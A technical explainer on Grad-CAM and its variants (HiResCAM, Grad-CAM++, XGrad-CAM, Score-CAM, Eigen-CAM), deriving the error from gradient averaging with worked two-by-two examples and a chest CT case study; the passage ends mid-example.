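# Grad-CAM and the distortions of coarse class-activation maps

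## What does Grad-CAM compute, and what would a correct map show?

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a method for explaining an image classifier's output. Given an image and a class such as "tiger cat", it produces a heatmap whose bright areas should mark the parts of the image that raised the classifier's score for that class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on almost any convolutional network without retraining, and researchers have applied it widely, including to medical scans.

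Grad-CAM is an attribution method, which means it gives each part of an input a score meant to reflect how much that part mattered to the network's output. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, found that heatmaps of such scores were enough to expose biases in simple settings but gave real users little help in complex ones. One explanation he considered is that a heatmap shows where the evidence lies but not what the network detected there.

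### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input, and each filter responds to some pattern, such as an edge in the early layers or perhaps an ear or a wheel in the late ones. The grid of one filter's responses is called a feature map, and the individual responses are called activations. Between convolutions the network usually applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Pooling layers shrink the grids by merging neighbouring values, often by keeping only the largest (max-pooling).

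Late feature maps are therefore small. Each position in a map, called a cell, depends on one part of the original image, called the cell's receptive field. The layers between the chosen feature maps and the output form the head, which turns the activations into one number per class, the class score. The softmax then converts the scores into probabilities, but explanation methods mostly start from the raw score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) generated images to maximise the raw score of a class rather than its probability, since a probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

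The same paper set out the simplest gradient explanation. Suppose the classifier were linear, so that the score for class $c$ on image $I$ was $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$. The size of each weight would then show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

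Here $w$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the input. For each pixel and colour channel, it gives the rate at which the score would change if the input value there changed slightly. One backward pass computes the whole gradient. To draw a map, Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. The input gradient without smoothing is called the vanilla gradient.

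### Why vanilla gradients look grainy

A vanilla gradient plotted as an image is mostly speckle. Some bright pixels cluster loosely around the object, and many others are scattered with no visible pattern. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives two possible explanations. The scattered pixels may really be central to the decision, or the derivative may vary so sharply with tiny changes in the input that its value at any one point means little.

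They supported the second reading with a small experiment. They added random noise to an image, too faint for a person to see, and moved in a straight line from the original to the noisy copy. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the partial derivatives for a single pixel changed greatly, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. This is good evidence that the gradient is unstable. It doesn't settle whether the instability is meaningless, because each derivative was the network's actual derivative at that point.

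Later work has looked for the cause inside the network, with several candidates:

- Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, blame the sharp transitions of ReLU networks, which sometimes rely on individual pixels.
- *Saliency strikes back* (2023) traces the grain mainly to max-pooling. Its authors measured a jump in the gradient's fine-grained content at each max-pooling step of a ResNet (a common type of network with shortcut connections between layers), and the gradients changed clearly when they substituted average-pooling.
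- Depth matters too, according to *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017). In a plain 50-layer network the gradients were indistinguishable from white noise, in which neighbouring values have nothing to do with each other. In a 50-layer ResNet some correlation survived.
- *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) instead puts the noise down to irrelevant features that the network fails to filter out on the way forward.

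These accounts can all be partly right. The first three attribute the speckle to the function that the network computes, which would make the speckled map an accurate picture of an irregular function. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method.

A gradient map that looks like a cloud of dots is hard to use, so *SmoothGrad* averages the gradients of about 50 noisy copies of the image to get a smoother one. With no ground truth to test against, Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye on two criteria. The first was visual coherence, meaning highlights on the object and not on the background. This criterion assumes that the network relies on the object. The second was class-specificity. For example, the map for "monkey" in a picture of a monkey and a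 spoon should concentrate on the monkey.

Selvaraju and colleagues mainly criticised the pixel-level methods of the time for not being class-specific. For example, Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, produced nearly identical maps for the cat and the dog in a photograph of both. They showed 43 crowd workers visualisations of images that contained exactly two labelled categories and asked which one each visualisation depicted. The workers answered correctly 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation and 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the same pixel map by a Grad-CAM heatmap.

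### Class activation mapping

Grad-CAM generalises an earlier method, class activation mapping or CAM, from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM needs a particular kind of head. After the last convolutional layer, the network must average each feature map down to a single number (global average pooling) and then apply one linear layer to those averages. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of feature map $k$ at cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of cells, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. The class score is then

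$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \; \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The second form only swaps the order of the sums, and CAM rests on that swap. The inner sum on the right is one number per cell, and averaging those numbers over the grid gives back the class score exactly. The grid of inner sums is the class activation map:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

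Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a plain sum, which changes only the constant $1/Z$, and set the final layer's bias to zero. They then enlarge the map to the size of the image. Each weight $w^c_k$ is a global weight, meaning it multiplies every cell of a feature map by the same number.

CAM requires a specific architecture that many networks of the period lacked. AlexNet and VGG, for example, ended in several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers with a convolutional layer and the pooling head, then retrain, so they could explain only the modified network, not the original. The modified networks were also less accurate. The share of images for which the top guess was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, though two extra convolutional layers brought AlexNet back to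 44.9%.

### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM removes that restriction. It replaces the global weights that CAM reads from the final layer with weights computed from gradients, which exist for any differentiable head.

The user first chooses a convolutional layer, usually the last. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that the last one is the best compromise because its filters respond to high-level content such as object parts, and it keeps the spatial grid that fully connected layers lose. They found that the earlier the layer, the worse the map. The user then runs the image through the network and stores the chosen layer's feature maps $A^k$.

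Next comes a backward pass from the raw score $y^c$, which stops at the stored feature maps and never reaches the pixels. It gives the derivative $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ for every cell of every feature map. Grad-CAM averages these derivatives over each feature map to get that map's global weight:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The averaging discards differences between cells of the same feature map. An ablation in the Grad-CAM paper replaced the average with the maximum and found almost no change in how well the maps located objects.

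The weights then combine the feature maps into a single grid, and a ReLU sets the negative cells to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM uses the ReLU to remove negative cells, which probably belong to other classes in the picture. In the localisation task of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a box drawn around the map's bright area has to match the object. The error rate was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. This supports using the ReLU to find objects, but not necessarily to describe the network's computation.

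To display the map, the user rescales the grid to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges it to the size of the image, typically by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cell values. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, call the enlargement acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. But these networks may not preserve them exactly, because a cell's receptive field need not coincide with the square of the image that the cell covers after enlargement.

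For a concrete case, take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and a network whose last convolutional layer produces 512 feature maps on a 7 by 7 grid:

| Stage | Array | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | colour values | 3 × 224 × 224 |
| Chosen layer | feature maps $A^k$ | 512 × 7 × 7 |
| Backward pass | gradients $\partial y^c/\partial A^k$ | 512 × 7 × 7 |
| Averaging | global weights $\alpha^c_k$ | 512 |
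| Weighted sum, ReLU, rescaling | coarse map $L^c$ | 7 × 7 |
| Enlargement | heatmap | 224 × 224 |

The finished heatmap has 50,176 pixels, and 49 numbers determine all of them. Each cell accounts for a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

On a network with the CAM head, the two methods agree. The derivative of the score with respect to any cell of map $k$ is $w^c_k / Z$, the same everywhere, so averaging changes nothing and $\alpha^c_k = w^c_k/Z$. The factor $1/Z$ disappears when the user rescales the map. A two-by-two example makes this visible. Let there be two feature maps, with weights $3$ and $-1$:

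$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both maps average to 1, so the class score is $3 - 1 = 2$. The global weights are $3/4$ and $-1/4$, and the weighted sum before the ReLU is

$$\tfrac{3}{4}A^1 - \tfrac{1}{4}A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its four cells add up to 2, the class score. The values in CAM's grid are all four times as large, but they give the same picture. After the ReLU and the rescaling, only the top-left cell is nonzero, with a value of 1. The picture no longer shows that the bottom row counted against the class, or how large the score was.

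ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all end in the CAM head, as Draelos and Carin point out, so Grad-CAM is the same as CAM at their last layer. The two methods differ on networks with other heads and at earlier layers.

### Three standards for a correct map

A map that covers the cat can look right and still misdescribe the network. Draelos and Carin give the example of a classifier that recognises trains by their tracks. A good explanation of this classifier should highlight the tracks, so it would score badly against an outline of the train. Faithfulness is how well an explanation agrees with what the network computes, rather than with what people expect to see. Measuring it requires choosing which fact about the computation the map should match, and studies of Grad-CAM have made three different choices.

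**The contribution map.** Suppose the head is a single linear layer with its own weight for every cell of every feature map. The class score then splits into one contribution per cell, plus a bias $b^c$:

$$y^c = \sum_{i,j} C^c_{ij} + b^c, \qquad C^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_{k,ij}\, A^k_{ij}$$

The grid $C^c$ is the contribution map, and a Grad-CAM map is correct by this standard if it matches $C^c$ up to scale, before the ReLU. Draelos and Carin use this test, which has an exact answer because the contributions are intermediate results in calculating the score. The test assumes that the head is linear and that the activation at a cell can stand for the part of the image beneath it. The first assumption rules out VGG, the main test network in the original Grad-CAM paper, because its head has several fully connected layers and its score doesn't split into cell contributions in this way.

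Some networks are built so that part of the image, the blind region, cannot affect the output. If a designer fixes at zero every weight that leads from certain cells to the output, then any pixel that influences only those cells cannot affect the class score. A correct map leaves such pixels blank. This standard assumes only that an input with no possible effect on the output deserves no credit for it, and I know of no attribution method whose defenders would object. The standard is weak, since an entirely blank map would meet it. Draelos and Carin set a stricter one by requiring a map to highlight only locations that the model used, since a pixel that could have affected the score may still go unused in a particular image.

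**The input gradient.** The last standard compares the explanation with the network's vanilla gradient. Mehrpanah and colleagues use this standard when they describe Grad-CAM as smoothing through a surrogate, a function other than the network, and losing faithfulness as a result. The standard assumes that a pixel matters as much as a tiny change in it would change the class score. Anyone who thinks the grain in vanilla gradients is meaningless fluctuation will reject that assumption. Saturation is another reason to doubt it, because a feature can strongly affect the score overall and still have a derivative near zero if the score no longer changes as the feature increases.

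A pixel's contribution to the output can differ from the output's sensitivity to that pixel, even in a linear model. Smilkov and colleagues describe a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, with black encoded as zero. Each pixel's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight, so the ball's pixels contribute nothing. The gradient at those pixels equals their weights, which may be large.

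## What is lost when Grad-CAM averages the gradients?

Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map, so every cell of that map gets the same weight. When the head is a single linear layer, the contribution map is an exact reference, and a few lines of algebra give the error from averaging. Draelos and Carin derived this error when they introduced HiResCAM (high-resolution class activation mapping), a variant of Grad-CAM without the averaging.

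### The error for a single linear layer

In the linear head that defines the contribution map, every cell of every feature map has its own weight $w^c_{k,ij}$. The derivative of the score with respect to an activation is simply that weight:

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = w^c_{k,ij}$$

The bias drops out because it doesn't depend on the activations. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero in CAM, but the map would have been the same if they hadn't.

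HiResCAM multiplies each gradient by the activation at the same cell, then adds the products over the feature maps:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_{k,ij}\, A^k_{ij} = C^c_{ij}$$

Before any ReLU, the HiResCAM map is the contribution map. A positive cell raised the score by the amount shown, and a negative cell lowered it. Despite the method's name, its grid is no finer than Grad-CAM's, and only the weighting within the grid is more detailed.

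Applying HiResCAM's method to pixels instead of feature maps gives an older method, gradient times input. HiResCAM therefore always assigns zero to a cell with zero activation, even if the absence of the feature is informative. The contributions in the black-ball example have the same limitation.

Grad-CAM replaces the weights of feature map $k$ with their average, $\bar w^c_k$. Before the ReLU, its map is $G^c_{ij} = \sum_k \bar w^c_k A^k_{ij}$, and it falls short of the contribution map by

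$$C^c_{ij} - G^c_{ij} = \sum_k \left(w^c_{k,ij} - \bar w^c_k\right) A^k_{ij}$$

Each feature map adds an error at every cell where it is active and the gradient differs from that map's average. Errors from different feature maps can cancel, but the method does not ensure that they do.

Adding up the error over the grid gives a simple total:

$$\sum_{i,j} C^c_{ij} - \sum_{i,j} G^c_{ij} = Z \sum_k \mathrm{Cov}\left(w^c_k, A^k\right)$$

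Here $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the covariance over the cells of one feature map. It is positive when the feature is most active where its weight is highest. Grad-CAM's map leaves out this part of the score, which comes from a feature being in the right place. It could be most of the score if the classifier relies heavily on position.

Selvaraju and colleagues describe the global weight as "a partial linearization" of the layers after the feature maps, one that captures how important a feature map is for the class. When the head is linear, the unaveraged gradient describes it exactly, so the approximation comes from the averaging.

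Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a single number, which can only rescale the map's pattern or flip its sign. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so each weighted feature map has a single sign throughout. A feature's real weights may support the class in one corner of the image and count against it in another, but Grad-CAM can only show that feature as support everywhere or as counter-evidence everywhere.

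### A two-by-two example

Take one feature map, a linear head and no bias:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying cell by cell gives the contributions, which add up to a class score of 6. The weights average to $(2 + 0 - 1 + 0)/4 = 0.25$, and Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by that number:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

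| Cell | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The Grad-CAM map has one bright cell, at the top left, and two cells that are half as bright because the feature is half as active there. One of those two cells lowered the score by 2. The other has a weight of zero, so no activation there could have changed the score. After the ReLU and rescaling, HiResCAM leaves only the top-left cell. The cells of the Grad-CAM map add up to 2. The HiResCAM cells add up to 6 before the ReLU, and the difference of 4 is the covariance term.

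A small change to the weights makes things worse. Set both weights in the right-hand column to −1:

$$w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The score is 4, and the top-left cell still raises it by 8. But the average weight is now −0.25, so the Grad-CAM map is the activations multiplied by a negative number, and the ReLU sets all of it to zero. A network with hundreds of feature maps is unlikely to produce a blank picture this way, because the other feature maps also contribute to the sum, but the strongest evidence from any single feature can still enter that sum with the wrong sign.

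In the first version of the example, averaging spread the credit from one cell to three. Real maps may often spread credit too widely as well, since a feature with a positive average weight gets credit wherever it is active. Draelos and Carin traced the calculation for one photograph and found that averaging gave more emphasis to feature maps that happened to cover more of the object. This was only one image, but crowd workers in the same study also tended to judge Grad-CAM's highlights bigger and smoother.

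A method that keeps the gradient of each cell can still fail to recover the contribution map if it then discards signs. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes LayerCAM as HiResCAM with a ReLU applied to the gradients before the multiplication. LayerCAM gives the same picture as HiResCAM in the example above, but the two can differ when there are several feature maps. At a cell where one feature adds 8 to the score and another subtracts 8, LayerCAM drops the negative term and gives 8, while the true contribution is zero.

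### Networks that end in global average pooling

On a network with the CAM head, the gradient is already the same at every cell of a feature map, which is why Grad-CAM matches CAM there, as Selvaraju and colleagues proved. Draelos and Carin extended the result to HiResCAM, which uses the same gradient, $w^c_k/Z$, without averaging it:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{w^c_k}{Z}\, A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\, M^c_{ij}$$

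Here $M^c$ is CAM's map, so all three methods give the same picture after rescaling. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM extend CAM to other networks in different ways.

This result means that the criticism does not apply to much ordinary use of Grad-CAM. In a standard ResNet, GoogLeNet or DenseNet, averaging the gradients does no harm at the last convolutional layer, which is the usual choice. There, Grad-CAM before the ReLU is the contribution map up to scale. The result does not carry over to earlier layers, because further convolutions and ReLUs lie between the feature maps and the score, and the gradients generally differ from cell to cell. Even at the last layer, the coarse grid and the enlargement can still cause errors.

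Pooling has a further effect that doesn't need a linear head. Let $F^k$ be the average of feature map $k$, and suppose that the score depends on the feature maps only through these averages, by any differentiable function $h$. Then

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial F^k}$$

The right-hand side is the same for every cell, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps for any $h$. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, note this for networks that apply a tanh, which squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1, after the linear layer. The two methods give different maps on their vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. This transformer reads its output from one extra position in the sequence rather than from an average over the patches.

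In *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026) converted malicious programs into images and sorted them into 17 families. Their network, MobileNetV2, ended in global average pooling followed by two fully connected layers, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM gave nearly identical maps. By the algebra above, the pooling layer is enough to explain the match on a grid of any size, though Bhavikatti and Stamp attributed it to the small 7 by 7 grid. Without pooling, the methods can disagree even on a grid of four cells, as in the example above.

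The maps match because both methods multiply each feature map by the same number, so the match is also no evidence that either map is faithful. With two dense layers after the pooling, the score no longer splits into one contribution per cell.

### Networks that end in several dense layers

Draelos and Carin's proof for HiResCAM doesn't cover heads with several dense layers, such as those of VGG and AlexNet, and Grad-CAM has no guarantee for them either. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient method guaranteed to produce, for every network and layer, a class-specific map that highlights only the places the network used.

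The proof fails because the gradient is no longer a fixed weight. It depends on which hidden units the image has switched on. Consider a single cell with activation $a$, a first dense layer with one hidden unit, and a second dense layer that computes the score:

$$u = \max(0,\, 3 - a), \qquad y = 4 - u$$

At $a = 5$ the hidden unit is off and the score is 4. A slight change in $a$ leaves the unit off, so the gradient is zero and HiResCAM leaves the cell blank. Yet the score would have been 1 at $a = 0$, so the presence of the feature raised it by 3. Gradients at the pixels saturate in the same way. Grad-CAM averages the same gradients, so it could colour the cell only if other cells of the feature map had nonzero gradients, which would be poor evidence of this cell's effect on the score.

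Such heads were common in medical imaging when Draelos and Carin (2021), in *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*, reviewed 11 published studies. They judged that in nine of them a visual explanation method could highlight places the network hadn't used, and eight of those nine included at least one network with several dense layers. The 11 studies were examples, not a systematic sample, and only three of the nine had published heatmaps, so the risk was hypothetical for the other six.

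They advise such studies to reduce the head to one dense layer and use HiResCAM. A designer who wants to keep the network's depth can add convolutional layers before the dense layer. This is sound advice for someone about to train a network, but, like CAM, it doesn't help with a network already in use.

### Distances measured on PASCAL VOC 2012

The algebra gives the form of the error, but its size depends on how much the weights of a trained network vary from cell to cell. Draelos and Carin measured the error on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with 20 labelled object classes.

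The two methods produce the same maps on a standard ResNet-34 or DenseNet-121, so these networks could not be used to compare them. The researchers therefore built variants without global average pooling. Each variant kept the convolutional layers pretrained on ImageNet and added a convolutional layer with 512 feature maps and a single dense layer. The researchers trained these networks on 7,087 images, using only whole-image labels, and computed the maps for 1,449 validation images.

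For each class they report the mean L2 distance between the Grad-CAM map and the contribution map. The L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding cells. It ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 over the 20 classes and two networks. These are the four classes with the largest distances and four others:

| Class | Modified DenseNet-121 | Modified ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
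| Airplane | 2.80 | 3.03 |
| Bird | 2.76 | 2.69 |
| Cat | 2.24 | 2.34 |
| Dog | 1.47 | 2.57 |
| Train | 1.12 | 1.56 |
| Person | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| Sofa | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Potted plant | 0.70 | 0.64 |

HiResCAM's distance is zero for every class because distance is measured from the contribution map, and on these networks HiResCAM is the contribution map by definition. The distance would be zero even if the weights were random. Grad-CAM's distance was almost certain to be above zero, since two networks without pooling were unlikely to learn equal weights at every cell. The new information from the experiment is how large Grad-CAM's distance is.

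That size is hard to interpret because an L2 distance grows with the number of cells and the range of values in the maps. A reader can't tell from the 3.03 for airplanes whether the map was a little too wide or centred on the wrong object. The same four classes have the largest distances in both networks, which suggests that the gap depends partly on the kind of image, not only on chance differences in one training run. These figures don't apply to the unmodified ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, where averaging changes nothing at the last layer.

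Draelos and Carin hold that an explanation method's accuracy for a class of networks can only be proved, not measured by experiment. This is reasonable for linear heads, where the distances illustrate the proof. It is less satisfying for heads with several dense layers, because it rules out testing where nobody has a proof.

### Lung findings in chest CT scans

The chest CT study gives a better idea of what the error can look like to a user. AxialNet, the network that Draelos and Carin built for it, looks for 80 kinds of abnormality in a scan. It treats the scan as a stack of $H$ horizontal slices. A convolutional network turns each slice $h$ into a set of small feature maps $z_h$, one linear layer scores the slice for each abnormality $m$, and the score for the whole scan is the average over slices:

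$$s_m = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} w_m z_h + b_m$$

The score is still linear in the feature maps. Its gradient at each slice is $w_m/H$, so multiplying gradient by activation again gives the exact contributions, and the HiResCAM proof extends to this design. Grad-CAM, adapted to three dimensions, averages the gradients over all cells in all slices. The weights are the same in every slice, so averaging across slices loses nothing, but averaging within a slice erases every difference between locations, such as between the middle of the chest, where the heart lies, and the lungs on either side.

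After training on RAD-ChestCT, a collection of 36,316 scans, they compared the two methods on the same network, scan and finding. For three lung findings, the Grad-CAM map pointed to the heart or the body wall while the HiResCAM map pointed to the lungs:

- groundglass, a hazy patch in the lung
- opacity, an area of lung that looks denser than it should
- aspiration, meaning inhaled material

In three other examples (atherosclerosis of the great vessels, interstitial lung disease and honeycombing), both maps looked reasonable. All six examples are illustrations selected for the paper, so they show that the error can move a highlight to the wrong organ, but not how often it does.

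They suggest that these lung findings, which look light grey on a scan, may activate features that detect light grey. The heart is a lighter grey than any lung tissue next to it, so those features respond even more strongly there. This fits the algebra well, because a global weight can't express that light grey tissue is evidence of disease in the lung but normal in the heart. They offer this as a hypothesis and didn't test which features were responsible.

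A highlight on the wrong organ can also accurately show what the network used. One version of AxialNet gave an overweight patient a high atherosclerosis score, and the HiResCAM map highlighted fat in the body wall instead of the vessel. The network had apparently learned to associate body fat with atherosclerosis. When a Grad-CAM map highlights the body wall, the user cannot tell whether the network used a shortcut or the map is wrong.

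To discourage such shortcuts, Draelos and Carin trained a second version with a penalty on positive HiResCAM values outside the organs where each abnormality can occur. They then measured how much of each map's highlighting fell inside those organs, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Labels and organ penalty | 21.4 | 27.6 |

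A higher score doesn't make a map more faithful, since the network may really be using the wrong organ. Training with the penalty raised HiResCAM's score by 6.9 points and Grad-CAM's by only 1.3. HiResCAM's rise is unsurprising, because the penalty acts directly on HiResCAM values. But on this network those values are the actual contributions, so the evidence for its predictions moved towards the right organs. Someone who monitored the training with Grad-CAM would have missed most of this improvement.

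They also compared several designs on a smaller set of 2,000 training scans. With global average pooling, both methods scored 15.7, as the equivalence result requires. When the model started from random weights instead of ImageNet weights, Grad-CAM scored 15.1 and HiResCAM scored 14.1, so Grad-CAM doesn't always place less of its highlighting in the right organ.

The pooled version was also the weaker classifier, with a median AUROC of 62.0 against 67.5 for AxialNet. AUROC is the chance, in per cent, that a classifier ranks a random scan with the abnormality above a random scan without it. This is one comparison on one dataset, but it is a reason to want an explanation method that doesn't require pooling, which discards information about position.

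HiResCAM maps go through the same ReLU and rescaling as Grad-CAM maps before display, and those steps still remove information. Draelos and Carin give the example of a scan that the network correctly classifies as free of an abnormality. Before the ReLU, its map has four cells with values of −3, 1, −4 and 1. These contributions add up to −5, which is strong evidence against the abnormality, but the displayed map shows the two positive cells at full brightness.

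## Can these maps highlight regions the network cannot see?

In the first two-by-two example of the previous section, Grad-CAM coloured a cell with a weight of zero. This can also happen in a real network with a blind region, a part of the image that cannot affect the output. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built such a network and tested Grad-CAM and seven other methods on it. Only HiResCAM, which multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell, left the blind region blank, while the others all use global weights.

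### How the variants choose their global weights

Most successors of Grad-CAM keep its final step, a weighted sum of the feature maps followed by a ReLU, and change only how they compute the global weights $\alpha^c_k$. Below, $g^k_{ij} = \partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ is the gradient at one cell.

Grad-CAM++ is meant for pictures with several objects of the same class, where Grad-CAM often highlights only some of them. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, blame the plain average. In their example, on a grid of 80 cells, the gradient is 1 wherever a feature is active and 0 elsewhere. Three features that are active at 15, 4 and 2 cells get weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the features that cover less of the picture fade from the map. Grad-CAM++ instead takes a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

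$$\alpha^c_k = \sum_{i,j} a^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right), \qquad a^k_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + \sum_{p,q} A^k_{pq}\,\dfrac{\partial^3 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}$$

Here $Y = \exp(y^c)$, because the raw score of a ReLU network has no useful higher derivatives. If the head consists of linear layers and ReLUs, the coefficient reduces to $1/(2 + g^k_{ij}\sum_{p,q} A^k_{pq})$ wherever the gradient isn't zero. Since the method drops negative gradients, no feature map can get a negative weight.

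XGrad-CAM comes from Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, who thought that averaging the gradients lacked a theoretical basis and looked for weights that satisfy two axioms, sensitivity and conservation. The result is an average that counts each gradient in proportion to the activation at the same cell:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}}$$

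For a linear head without a bias, the XGrad-CAM map before the ReLU sums to the class score, so it recovers the covariance term that Grad-CAM leaves out. In the first two-by-two example, the weight becomes $(8-2)/8 = 0.75$ and the cells of the map sum to 6, the class score. But the method still distributes that total in proportion to activation. The top-left cell gets 3 and the two bottom cells get 1.5 each, although one bottom cell lowered the score and the other had no effect.

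Score-CAM does without gradients. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, objected that gradients can vanish when the score saturates, and that a feature map with a high Grad-CAM weight may contribute little. In one example, the feature map with the highest of three weights raised the score least when they used it to mask the image. Score-CAM therefore measures that rise directly. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it and runs the result through the network. If $H^k$ is the mask, $f^c$ the network's score for class $c$ and $I_b$ a baseline image, the weights are

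$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{\exp(S_k)}{\sum_l \exp(S_l)}, \qquad S_k = f^c(I \odot H^k) - f^c(I_b)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. This is a softmax over feature maps, so the weights are always positive.

Ablation-CAM, by Desai and Ramaswamy, makes the opposite intervention. It sets one feature map to zero and measures how much the score falls, from $y^c$ to $y^c_k$:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{y^c - y^c_k}{y^c}$$

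Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues (2023), in *MetaCAM*, say both methods were motivated by the concern that saturated gradients make maps noisy or faint. Both require one forward pass per feature map, and a layer usually has hundreds. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* reports that Score-CAM needs more than 32 hours to explain a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, while Grad-CAM needs 30 minutes.

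Opti-CAM, by Zhang, Torres and colleagues, finds its weights by optimisation. It looks for the map that, used as a mask, gives the masked image the highest class score:

$$\alpha^c = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta^*), \qquad \beta^* = \arg\max_\beta \; f^c(I \odot H_\beta)$$

Here $H_\beta$ is the weighted sum of feature maps with weights $\mathrm{softmax}(\beta)$, enlarged and rescaled.

Eigen-CAM departs furthest from the original. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, wanted maps that would still find the object when the classifier was wrong, so they left out the class score altogether. Arrange the activations in a matrix $O$ with one row per cell and one column per feature map, and let $v$ be its first principal direction, the combination of feature maps that captures the most variation. The map is

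$$L = O\,v, \qquad \text{or} \qquad L_{ij} = \sum_k v_k A^k_{ij}$$

Written cell by cell, Eigen-CAM is a weighted sum like the other CAMs, with $v_k$ as the global weight, although Kaczmarek and colleagues say it doesn't follow the general CAM formula. Unlike the other methods' weights, $v_k$ is the same for every class. As *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) points out, an Eigen-CAM map therefore doesn't reflect contributions to the prediction.

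Bany Muhammad and Yeasin count this as a strength. They added adversarial noise to two photographs, too faint for a person to notice but enough to make the network predict a different class. The Grad-CAM maps changed, while the Eigen-CAM maps stayed almost identical and still covered the object. This stability is useful for finding objects, but a map that stays the same when the prediction changes can't explain why the prediction changed.

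### Why a better global weight does not help

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, one above the other, and a network has a single feature map that detects dogs. The grid has three cells from top to bottom, and the linear head has no connection to the bottom one:

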